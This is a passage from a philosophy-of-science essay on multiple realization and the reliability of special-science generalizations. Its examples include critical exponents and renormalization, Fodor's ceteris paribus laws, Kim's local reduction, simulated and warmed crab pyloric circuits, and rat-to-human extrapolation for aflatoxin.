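Callender and Cohen's alternative develops an account of laws due to Mill, Ramsey and David Lewis. On this account, truths about the world can be organized into many different systems of axioms. Adding axioms makes a system more informative but less simple, and the laws are the axioms of the system that best balances informativeness and simplicity. A system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary, as Goodman's "grue" illustrates, so Lewis allowed only terms for perfectly natural properties. Callender and Cohen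 objected that even someone who had seen the whole history of the world could not tell which properties those are. They proposed instead that laws are relative to the kinds a science has chosen. Malthus's law is a law if it belongs to the best system stated in terms of ecological kinds, whatever the best system for physics may be.

On this view, physics has no special status in disputes about conspiracy. A physicist may wonder why the particles in rabbits conform to Malthus's law, but an ecologist could equally wonder why rabbits always fall back to the ground after they jump, since ecology has no law of gravity. Callender and Cohen concluded that there will always be some patterns that are probable according to one science but brute facts according to another.

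This is a good account of why ecologists needn't consult physicists before they call something a law, but it is a less satisfactory answer to Kim. Any choice of kinds can have a best system, including one that contains jade or grue. Callender and Cohen would set such systems aside because scientists aren't interested in them, but that lack of interest doesn't explain why predictions about grue fail. A best system also summarizes all events, including future ones, so to know that Malthus's law belongs to it, ecologists would already need some reason to expect the law to keep holding.

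The account also permits ecologists and physicists to assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose an ecologist puts the probability that a farm's rabbit population will double at 0.9, and a physicist with the best system of physics puts it at 0.1. The farmer has to decide how much fencing to buy, and relativizing the probabilities to the two sciences doesn't give the farmer a reason to choose either one.

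### Fluids and magnets at the critical point

In some cases, physicists can explain why different materials behave alike without a probability map of the whole universe. Robert Batterman argued in 2000 that multiple realization is an instance of what physicists call universality, and that the way physicists explain universality removes Fodor's mystery. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, introduces the idea with rainbows, which have the same pattern of bands even though raindrops differ in size and shape from one shower to the next. We can explain a particular rainbow by describing the drops that produced it, but even a complete collection of such explanations might not explain why different drops produce the same pattern.

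Batterman's main example concerns boiling. When someone heats liquid water and steam together in a strong sealed container, the liquid becomes less dense and the steam denser. At 647 kelvins, and the right pressure, the two become indistinguishable. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide reaches its own critical point at only 304 kelvins. Just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapor follows a power law:

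density difference ∝ *ε*^*β*

Here *ε* is the fraction by which the temperature is below the critical temperature, so *ε* is 0.01 when the fluid is one percent below it. The exponent *β* determines how quickly the difference vanishes.

In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared eight fluids: neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane. He divided each fluid's temperatures and densities by their values at its critical point, and the data from all eight fell on the same curve. The lecture notes *Law of corresponding states* give his formula, in which the difference between the liquid and vapor densities, as a multiple of the critical density, is 3.5 × *ε*^(1/3), where *ε* is how far the temperature is below the critical temperature, as a fraction of the critical temperature. The difference is 0.7 at 0.8 percent below the critical temperature and 0.35 at 0.1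 percent below it.

The simplest theories predict an exponent of 1/2, not 1/3. Under van der Waals's equation, for example, the difference should have fallen by about 65 percent between those two temperatures, rather than by half.

Magnets also have critical temperatures, above which they lose their magnetic order, and some have the same exponent as fluids. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek measured an exponent of about 0.335 for the magnetic order in manganese fluoride. Physicists study such magnets with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that can each point only up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors. The table compares values that Batterman takes from a 1971 article by the physicist Leo Kadanoff with current ones:

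| Transition | Exponent in 1971 | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest theory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Liquid and vapor (carbon dioxide, xenon) | 0.35 | about 0.326 |
| Ising model in three dimensions | 0.315 | 0.3264 |
| Superfluid helium | 0.359 | about 0.349 |
| Ising model in two dimensions | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In 1971 the three-dimensional cases were close enough, within measurement error, to count as one group, and Batterman treats them as one. More precise work has since separated superfluid helium from the others, but helium's ordinary liquid-vapor transition belongs with the other fluids. A single curve published in Physics Today (1977) fitted two forms of helium along with xenon, carbon dioxide and water.

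The physicists had to adjust two constants separately for each of the five fluids to fit them to that curve. So the exponent carries over from one fluid to another, but other quantities do not. Someone who had studied only xenon could predict how quickly the density difference vanishes in water, but not the temperature at which it vanishes.

### How renormalization removes detail

The simplest theories fail near the critical point because they replace the neighbors of each molecule with an average. This leaves out the structure of the fluid, which contains droplets of liquid within bubbles of vapor within larger droplets, and so on over a huge range of sizes. As the course notes *Universality and the Renormalisation Group Theory of Critical Phenomena* explain, such theories include interactions among only a few particles at a time and neglect correlations over larger distances.

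Renormalization is a method for dealing with all these sizes in turn. For the Ising model it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks two magnets wide, and treat each block as a single larger magnet.
2. Find the forces between blocks that would produce the same large-scale behavior as the original forces.
3. Repeat the procedure with the blocks.

Each round halves the size of the largest droplets as measured in blocks, so the new description resembles that of a material farther from its critical point. Calculations for the three-dimensional model imply that each round multiplies *ε* by about 3.0 and the suitably rescaled magnetization *m* by about 1.43. If *m* is proportional to *ε*^*β* both before and after the round, 1.43 equals 3.0^*β*, so *β* = log 1.43 / log 3.0, or about 0.33.

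The same calculation shows why most details don't affect the exponent. Suppose two magnets differ only in how strongly each atom interacts with its second-nearest neighbors. Each round shrinks this difference to about 56 percent of its previous size or less. After ten rounds, when the blocks are about 1,000 atoms wide, at most about 0.3 percent of the difference remains. The two magnets therefore have the same exponent, although their critical temperatures differ.

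The few features that do not shrink away are the number of spatial dimensions, the range of the forces (if it is very long) and the symmetry of the order. In an Ising magnet the order can be up or down, and in a fluid a region can be more or less dense than average. Both have two opposite options, so they share an exponent. The order in superfluid helium can point in any direction in a plane, and its exponent is different.

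Batterman emphasizes that the common behavior is stable. A physicist can include an adjustable number *λ* in the equations for a material, so that changing *λ* from 0 to 1 turns the forces in nickel, for example, into those in iron. The critical temperature changes along the way, but the exponent stays the same. In Batterman's view, explaining universality requires explaining both this stability and why only dimension and symmetry matter.

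### A common physical property

In 1974 Fodor asked why things of different physical kinds shouldn't share projectible descriptions. Xenon and manganese fluoride share one, though they are at least as different as jadeite and nephrite. A physicist who has measured a critical exponent in one has good reason to expect the same exponent in the other. The predicate "is a fluid or a magnet of the Ising type" supports induction very well near the critical point, even though it looks poorly suited to it.

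A reductionist can answer that the two materials share a physical property. Both are three-dimensional systems with short-range forces and an order that can take either of two opposite forms. Physicists can state this property in their own vocabulary, so by Endicott's definition critical behavior does not vary deeply with respect to physics. Shapiro would presumably add that materials with the same relevant property are not different realizations in any interesting sense.

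Alexander Franklin goes further and argues that the explanation by renormalization is itself reducible, though Batterman and others have presented it as a serious obstacle to reduction. One apparent obstacle is that the mathematics treats materials as infinite, while real ones are finite. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011), also by Kadanoff, cites a theorem that perfectly sharp transitions occur only in infinitely large systems. But the idealization is harmless here, because a sample one centimeter wide behaves almost exactly as an infinite one would at any temperature an experimenter can reach. The droplets would grow as large as the container only if the temperature were within roughly one part in a trillion of the critical temperature.

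The reductionist is therefore right about the metaphysics of this case, and universality is no evidence for basic laws outside physics. It supports autonomy only on Loewer's light reading. The case is less favorable to Kim's inductive argument, because the similarity that supports induction is not chemical, just as it is not among objects with a mass of two grams. Physicists found this similarity by working out which differences matter on a large scale.

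### From nerve impulses to pain

Batterman proposed in 2000 that the same strategy could explain the multiple realization of psychological properties, but the mathematics of renormalization is unlikely to transfer directly. It works near critical points because no particular size matters between the spacing of the atoms and the largest droplets. In a brain, the sizes of synapses, cells and cortical layers all matter. Universality also preserves only a few quantities, while psychologists want to predict many effects of pain.

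Some neuroscientists think that brains operate near a critical point. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex follow a power law, in which large bursts are rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. If the cortex is near a critical point, we might be able to predict the sizes of bursts in a differently built brain, but it would not follow that random pains make the owner of that brain anxious.

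The more general strategy of finding out which details matter is already useful in physiology. Franklin (2022) uses it in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences* against Fodor's claim that autonomy is mysterious. His example is the nerve signal, which is autonomous from the motions of the individual ions that cross the cell membrane. Franklin argues that this autonomy is genuine, and that explaining it reductively does not explain it away.

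A simplified account of the nerve impulse shows how that is possible. When the voltage across the membrane passes a threshold, channels open and let in sodium ions, which raise the voltage further and open more channels. Each channel opens partly at random. But if a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels and each is open with a probability of one half, the proportion open will usually be within one percentage point of 50 percent. Once we know the voltage and the state of the channels, knowing the path of each ion would hardly improve our prediction of the impulse.

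This justifies inferences from one human nerve impulse to the next, although no two involve the same motions of ions. The case is more like temperature in a gas than like humans and Martians. We could extend it to the hydraulic nerves imagined earlier by replacing voltage with pressure and channels with valves. If the valves opened above a threshold pressure, let in more fluid and then took a moment to reset, the same equations could describe both kinds of nerve. A physiologist who had studied only human nerves could then expect a Martian nerve to pause briefly after each impulse.

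There are no equations of this kind for pain and anxiety. To find out whether random pains still cause anxiety at every stage, a psychologist would need something like Batterman's *λ*, a way of gradually changing a model of a human brain into a model of a Martian one. Nobody knows which features of the human brain such a model would have to keep.

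## Exceptions to laws and inference from one type of system to another

Scientists often have to generalize before they know which features of a system matter. Toxicologists who feed a chemical to rats use the results to estimate its danger to people, although they can trace only some of what the chemical does in either species. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how strong a generalization they need. Someone might make any of three claims against a special science such as psychology:

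- psychology has no strict laws, because all its generalizations have exceptions;
- psychology has no unified laws, because no single law covers every kind of creature that has a given mental state;
- psychology has no reliable generalizations, so nobody can depend on it for predictions.

Kim and Fodor agreed that the laws of psychology are not strict. Kim expected detailed laws about human psychology to be statistical or to hold only other things being equal, and he thought the same was true of human anatomy and physiology. He and Fodor disagreed about whether psychology has unified laws.

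Even if Kim was right that there are no laws about multiply realized kinds, there may still be reliable generalizations about them. If all jadeite and all nephrite were green, "jade is green" would have no exceptions and a jeweler could depend on it, but only examining both minerals would show this. Kim allowed that anyone who wants a psychology of all species can have one, as a conjunction of separate theories, but he advised them to "be careful, above all, with your inductions". His arguments count against inferences from one type of creature to another, not against generalizations that psychologists have tested in each type.

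### Why special-science laws have exceptions

In 1974 Fodor argued that multiple realization explains how the laws of a special science can have exceptions when the laws of physics have none. On the standard account of reduction, an exception to a special-science law would require an exception to a physical law or a bridge law. Fodor did not want the unity of science to depend on exceptions to physical laws. An exception to a bridge law would be worse for a physicalist, since there could then be a psychological event that was not the corresponding physical event.

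Fodor's looser picture avoids the problem. Suppose that many physical states realize S₁, and that physical laws lead from nearly all of them to some realizer of S₂. If one unusual realizer leads to something else, S₁ will occur without S₂, but no physical law will have failed. In most people who share the pedestrian's intention to dial the final 1 of the emergency number, the physical processes end with a finger on the button, but they don't in someone who is about to faint. Fodor wrote that "even where the spirit is willing, the flesh is often weak." A physiologist can explain the lapse, but it gives a psychologist no reason to revise the generalization.

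If exceptions come from particular realizers, however, they will tend to cluster. Imagine a space station with 990 humans and 10 Martians, where random pains make every human anxious and no Martian anxious. "Random pains cause anxiety" is true of 99 percent of the residents, so predictions about residents picked at random will rarely be wrong, but the generalization fails for every Martian. A good overall record therefore doesn't show that a generalization will hold for a new realizer.

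Fodor returned to exceptions in his 1991 article "You Can Fool Some of the People ...", a reply to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Schiffer doubted that the phrase "other things being equal" adds anything definite to a psychological generalization. For example, "people try to get what they want, other things being equal" may mean only that people try to get what they want except when they don't.

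Fodor's reply used the idea of a completer, a further condition that is sufficient for the effect when combined with a given realizer, although neither is sufficient alone. For the brain state that realizes the intention to dial 1, the completer includes a working arm and a telephone within reach. Most exceptions occur because the completer is missing. But Fodor also allowed for realizers that have no completer for a particular effect. He held that the law can still be true if those realizers have completers for many other laws about the same state.

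This allows ceteris paribus laws to have many exceptions. Suppose the Martian pain state has completers for pulling away, wanting relief and many other effects of pain, but none for anxiety. "Random pains cause anxiety, other things being equal" could then be a true law about pain in general, even though it never holds for Martians. Fodor can keep his unified law, but a psychologist who knows it is a law still has no assurance that the next type of creature will conform to it.

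The account also seems to allow too many laws. Some people have a habit of whistling when thirsty. Together, the thirst and the habit are sufficient for whistling, but neither is sufficient alone. Any human realizer of thirst could have such a habit as its completer, so "thirsty people whistle, other things being equal" appears to qualify as a law. To exclude it, Fodor would have to explain why "other things being equal" covers a working arm but not a habit of whistling.

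### Generalizations that hold over a range

James Woodward argued in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* that we should ask how far a generalization would still hold if things changed, and worry less about whether it is a law. According to Hooke's law, for example, if one newton stretches a spring by two centimeters, two newtons will stretch it by four. This fails if someone pulls the spring so hard that it stays stretched, but within its range the law correctly describes what would happen if we changed the force.

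Woodward's test uses interventions, which are changes to a cause that affect the outcome, if at all, only through that cause. Pulling harder on a spring is an intervention on the force. A generalization is invariant if it would still hold under at least some interventions. The generalization about copper coins in a pocket fails this test. Generalizations also vary in stability, which depends on how many changes in background conditions they would hold under.

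A change of realizer is one such change, so we can ask across which realizers a generalization is stable. Hooke's law holds for springs of steel, brass and many other materials, though each spring has its own stiffness and breaking point. The explanation is mostly mathematical. If a spring's restoring force varies smoothly with its extension and is zero at rest, the graph of force against extension is normally close to a straight line for small enough extensions. Someone who had studied only steel springs could use this reasoning to predict that a brass spring will obey Hooke's law for small extensions, but could not predict its stiffness.

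Woodward's view suits the special sciences better than a demand for strict laws, because a generalization about pain could be useful even if it held only for vertebrates. But we can't use his view to determine where a generalization stops holding. We have a mathematical reason to expect Hooke's law to hold for springs made of untested materials, whereas psychologists would have to find a similar reason for pain or test other creatures.

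### Reduction one species at a time

Kim's own proposal was to build the range into the laws by means of local reduction, with separate bridge laws for each species or type of structure. These have the form

S → (Mᵢ ↔ Pᵢ)

which means that in anything of structure S, the mental state Mᵢ occurs if and only if the physical state Pᵢ does. A local reduction of the generalization about anxiety would go like this:

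1. In humans, pain occurs if and only if the human pain state occurs.
2. In humans, anxiety occurs if and only if the human anxiety state occurs.
3. In humans, random occurrences of the human pain state cause the human anxiety state.
4. Therefore, in humans, random pains cause anxiety.

The third step belongs to neurophysiology. A derivation for Martians would need different bridge laws and a different physiology, and the human derivation does not guarantee that a Martian one exists.

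Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer had required only that a realizer be sufficient for the mental state. Kim thought it should also be necessary within each type of structure. He imagined engineers designing a system with a certain psychology, who have to control when the system is in pain. Knowing one state that produces pain is not enough, because some other state might produce it when they don't want it to. They need a condition that is present in that system exactly when pain is. Kim conceded that if the system has backup mechanisms, this condition will be a disjunction. Local reduction can therefore involve the same sort of disjunction that Kim distrusted in the general case.

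Block objected that local reduction avoids the question of what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Pereboom and Kornblith argued that if the answer is "nothing", Kim has in effect eliminated pain. Kim answered that all pains meet the functional specification H, and that functionalists can't say more than this. He admitted that pain in general might not survive as a property, but said that human pain and canine pain would. There are also no scientific laws about tables as such, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no tables. On this view, psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science."

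A further objection is that even a species may be too broad for a bridge law, given how much brains vary between people and within one person's life. Kim granted that this may be true and gave two replies. First, neurophysiologists look for the neural basis of mental states in a whole species because they believe, probably with good reason, that its members don't differ hugely. Second, large differences would not affect his metaphysical claim, because each person's psychology would still depend on that person's neurobiology, even if hardly anyone else shared the relevant types of structure. He called it a "fortunate fact" that people are alike enough for a human psychology to be possible.

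The reply about metaphysics does not help with induction. If each type of structure had a single member, every person would have their own bridge laws, and we could learn nothing about one person by studying another. Psychologists who generalize about people must therefore rely on Kim's claim that members of a species have similar realizers. Physiologists have studied how similar realizers need to be in a much simpler nervous system.

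### Twenty million model circuits

In the digestive circuit of lobsters and crabs, three groups of nerve cells fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) ran the simulations mentioned earlier to find out how precisely an animal has to tune this circuit's cells and connections.

Their model had one cell for each group and seven synapses, the connections through which one cell inhibits another. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They also made five versions of two of the cells and six of the third. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ combinations.

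| | Number of circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Cells fired in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Rhythm also matched real lobsters in 15 respects | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The stricter test used recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if all 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst of firing, were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

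The circuits that passed varied widely. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every property that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of the three cells, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from the second group of cells to the third, was weak in 99.9 percent of the successful circuits. Earlier experiments had found it to be weak in real animals too. A physiologist who had studied a few successful circuits could expect this synapse to be weak in the next one, but could not predict the strengths of the other six.

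A simulation does not prove that real animals vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question the inference from the models to the animals. Measurements have since supported part of the conclusion. According to Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, a given property of the circuit typically varies two- to sixfold between animals.

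Marder also warns against studying an average animal. In an earlier simulation, 164 model cells all fired a single spike in each burst, though they differed in their electrical properties. When the modelers built a cell with the average of those properties, it fired three. If human brains vary in a similar way, the average brain may not be the realizer of anything.

These results complicate Kim's reply about neurophysiologists. Neurophysiologists' success in generalizing about a species doesn't show that its members have closely similar realizers, because circuits with quite different settings can produce the same rhythm. Kim could say that the shared wiring defines the relevant type of structure, and that each bridge law contains a disjunction of the many settings that work. But neurophysiologists make successful predictions about animals whose settings they haven't measured, so they don't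 need to know which disjunct applies.

### Crabs in warm water

The circuits could still behave alike under one set of conditions but differently under others. Marder's laboratory tested this possibility by warming different circuits. Warming affects every process in a nerve cell, some much more than others.

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues gradually warmed the nervous systems of seven crabs from 7 to 23°C. The motor rhythm became about four times as fast, rising from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group of cells kept firing at the same point in the cycle. This was surprising because the underlying processes did not speed up equally. One potassium current shuts off 3.78 times as fast for every 10 degrees of warming, or about 8.4 times as fast (3.78^1.6) over 16 degrees. Over the same range, the ease with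 which current flows into one of the cells only doubled.

Similar behavior at one temperature does not guarantee similar behavior at others. The same researchers simulated 1,270 versions of a single cell, all of which fired in regular bursts at 23.5°C. Only 60.5 percent of them kept bursting at every temperature down to 7°C and sped up steadily as it got warmer. Real crabs do better, and they need to, because their temperature can vary from 8 to 24°C in a single summer day in shallow water.

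A second experiment tested what happens outside the normal range. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept 11 crabs at 7°C, nine at 11°C and 12 at 19°C for at least three weeks. They then removed each crab's stomach nervous system and warmed it in steps of four degrees, from 7 to 31°C. Up to 23°C, the three groups behaved almost identically. Above that, the timing varied much more from crab to crab. Some circuits kept a good rhythm at 31°C, while others became irregular or stopped. Circuits from crabs used to cold water did worse. The rhythm returned when the circuits cooled.

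The circuits also failed in different ways. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the cells that set the circuit's pace. Below 23°C, these cells behaved much as they do in the whole circuit. Above 23°C, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. A physiologist who had worked only at ordinary temperatures would have had no reason to expect these differences.

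Acidity gave a similar result. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) found that making the surrounding fluid very acidic or very alkaline had few obvious effects until the circuits were almost hot enough to fail, which happened at lower temperatures than usual. Someone who tested acidity only in cool water might have concluded that it makes no difference.

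Some of the findings extend to other species. Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, recorded the rhythm in two previously untested species of shore crab. The same three groups of cells fired in the same order, and the circuits again broke down in different ways when they got too hot. But the rhythm stayed regular over a range of more than 30 degrees, and the upper limit rose in crabs that had lived in warmer water. So the firing order carried over between species, but the temperature limits had to be measured again. The crabs' common ancestry helps to explain why so much carried over.

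In the newest experiment, Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026, *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*) recorded from both the nerves and the muscles they control while warming the tissue. The nerves kept firing rhythmically and their signals still reached the muscles, but the contractions weakened and failed first. When the researchers stimulated warm muscles at the slow rate typical of cold water, the muscles contracted even less, so the faster rhythm of warm nerves partly made up for the weakness. One therefore could not infer from a healthy nerve rhythm that a warm crab's stomach was working normally.

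These studies support Woodward's approach. The generalization that the cells fire in a fixed order, each at a fixed point in the cycle, is not a strict law, but it is stable across large differences in the circuit's settings and across the temperatures crabs normally experience. However, the studies cover different settings of only one basic design, so we can't infer from them how well a finding would carry over to an animal that produces a similar rhythm with a different arrangement of cells.

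### From rats to people

Scientists who test drugs and poisons on animals have to infer across greater differences, from one species to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined their reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), beginning with a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To use rats as a guide to people, we need to know that a chemical works in the same way in both, but if we already knew how it works in people, we wouldn't need to test it on rats.

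One of Steel's main examples is aflatoxin B₁, a poison made by molds that grow on peanuts and corn. It causes liver cancer in rats. In a 1974 experiment by Gerald Wogan and colleagues, all 28 rats that ate food with 100 parts per billion of aflatoxin developed liver tumors. Adult mice can tolerate far more. Rats and mice resemble each other more closely than either resembles people, so overall similarity does not tell us which is the better guide to people.

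Toxicologists answered the question by studying what the liver does with the poison:

1. Enzymes convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound, an epoxide.
2. Another enzyme can attach the epoxide to a molecule called glutathione, which makes it harmless.
3. Any epoxide that escapes can bind to DNA and cause mutations, some of which lead to cancer.

Rats, mice and people all produce the epoxide. The important difference is how well they detoxify it. Mice have a form of the second enzyme that is extremely good at this, while the human liver has very little ability to do it. People are more like rats in this respect, so the results from rats are better evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans.

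In 2010 Zoran Ilic and colleagues confirmed the explanation by breeding mice without the protective enzyme and giving them aflatoxin. Three hours later, these mice had over 100 times as much aflatoxin bound to their liver DNA as ordinary mice. They also died from doses that hardly harmed ordinary mice.

Steel proposes to avoid the circle by comparing the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. Researchers can often check even fewer stages by looking near the end of the process. If aflatoxin causes cancer only by damaging DNA, for example, a toxicologist can compare the DNA damage in each species, because any important difference at an earlier stage should show up there.

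Checking one stage can be enough when the others are already likely to be the same. Suppose a process has ten stages. From experience with other chemicals, toxicologists think that nine are each 99 percent likely to be the same in rats and people, and that the tenth is 50 percent likely to be. If the stages are independent, the probability that all ten are the same is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. If the toxicologists check the tenth stage and find that it is the same, the probability rises to 0.99⁹, or about 0.91.

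For Martians, we might have to put the probability at 50 percent for every stage. The chance that all ten match would then be about 1 in 1,000, and checking one stage would raise it only to about 1 in 500. Steel's method works for rats because we already have good reason to expect most of the process to be the same, largely because mammals share a common ancestry. Humans and Martians would not, which is why Millikan thought they would need separate psychologies. Partial knowledge of a mechanism therefore supports an inference only when we also have reason to be confident about the parts we haven't examined.

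Even when a causal conclusion carries over from one species to another, the size of the effect may not. In a study of 18,244 men in Shanghai, published in 1994, men with signs of aflatoxin exposure but no hepatitis B were 3.4 times as likely to develop liver cancer as men with neither. Hepatitis B alone multiplied the risk by 7.3, but men with both had 59 times the risk. The rat experiments could not reveal this interaction because the rats had no hepatitis B. The experiments supported the conclusion that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in people, but not an estimate of how much it causes.

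### How common is multiple realization?

Some philosophers see the success of animal research as evidence against multiple realization. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists map the human brain partly by studying monkeys and cats, which would make little sense if similar mental processes had unrelated neural bases in each species. They suspected that multiple realization seems common only because philosophers describe mental states broadly and brain states in fine detail. If we call human and octopus hunger the same state despite their many differences, we should use an equally broad standard when we compare brains.

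Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, also think that natural cases of multiple realization are "relatively uncommon". They think a real case has to count against the theory that mental states are brain states, so minor variation among brains is not enough. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they require, roughly, that the science of the realizers classify them as different kinds, and that the differences help explain how each realizer does what they all do. The crab circuits would probably fail this test because physiologists classify them all as the same circuit, even though their different settings help explain how each produces the rhythm.

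Polger and Shapiro add that multiple realization would not justify the special sciences even if it were common in some of them. If mental processes turned out to be computations that almost any material could perform, this would still not explain why we need geology or meteorology, since the processes they study are not abstract computations. Polger and Shapiro prefer to say that a science is justified if it provides causal explanations in Woodward's sense, by identifying what makes a difference to what. They regard this as sufficient but perhaps not necessary, because some sciences may explain things in other ways. By this standard, psychology can be a legitimate science even if each mental state is identical with a single type of brain state.

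Aizawa and Gillett take the opposite view of the evidence in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, arguing that many human psychological properties have different neural realizers in different people, and even in one person at different times. On their account, the properties of a system's parts realize a property of the whole when they together give the whole the powers that define that property. Different sets of parts can contribute different powers and still realize the same property.

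Much of their evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In macaque monkeys, the arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles varies from one animal to another, and so does the size of the bands of cells that favor one eye. Even in adult animals, a few of the tiny spines through which nerve cells receive signals appear or disappear over months. An older example is language, which usually depends on the left side of the brain in right-handed people but can shift to the right side after an injury.

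Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists can't yet connect most of these variations with the powers that define a mental ability. So some of the variation may be irrelevant to how people see, just as a watch's color is irrelevant to how it keeps time. The crab studies are stronger in this respect, because physiologists can simulate how each setting contributes to the rhythm.

They also reject the argument from scientific practice. They argue that if several sets of neural properties realize one psychological property, psychologists and neuroscientists have more reason to check their theories against each other. For example, if patients with the same memory problem have two different kinds of damage, psychologists have a reason to look for differences in the patients' behavior that they had missed.

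The dispute affects how much of psychology Kim's argument threatens. If Polger and Shapiro are right, most mental states of humans and other familiar animals are not multiply realized, so the argument hardly applies to them. If Aizawa and Gillett are right, psychologists have been generalizing across different realizers all along, often successfully, so multiple realization alone isn't enough to make an induction fail. We can't infer from either view what to expect of Martians, who don't share our kind of brain or our ancestry.
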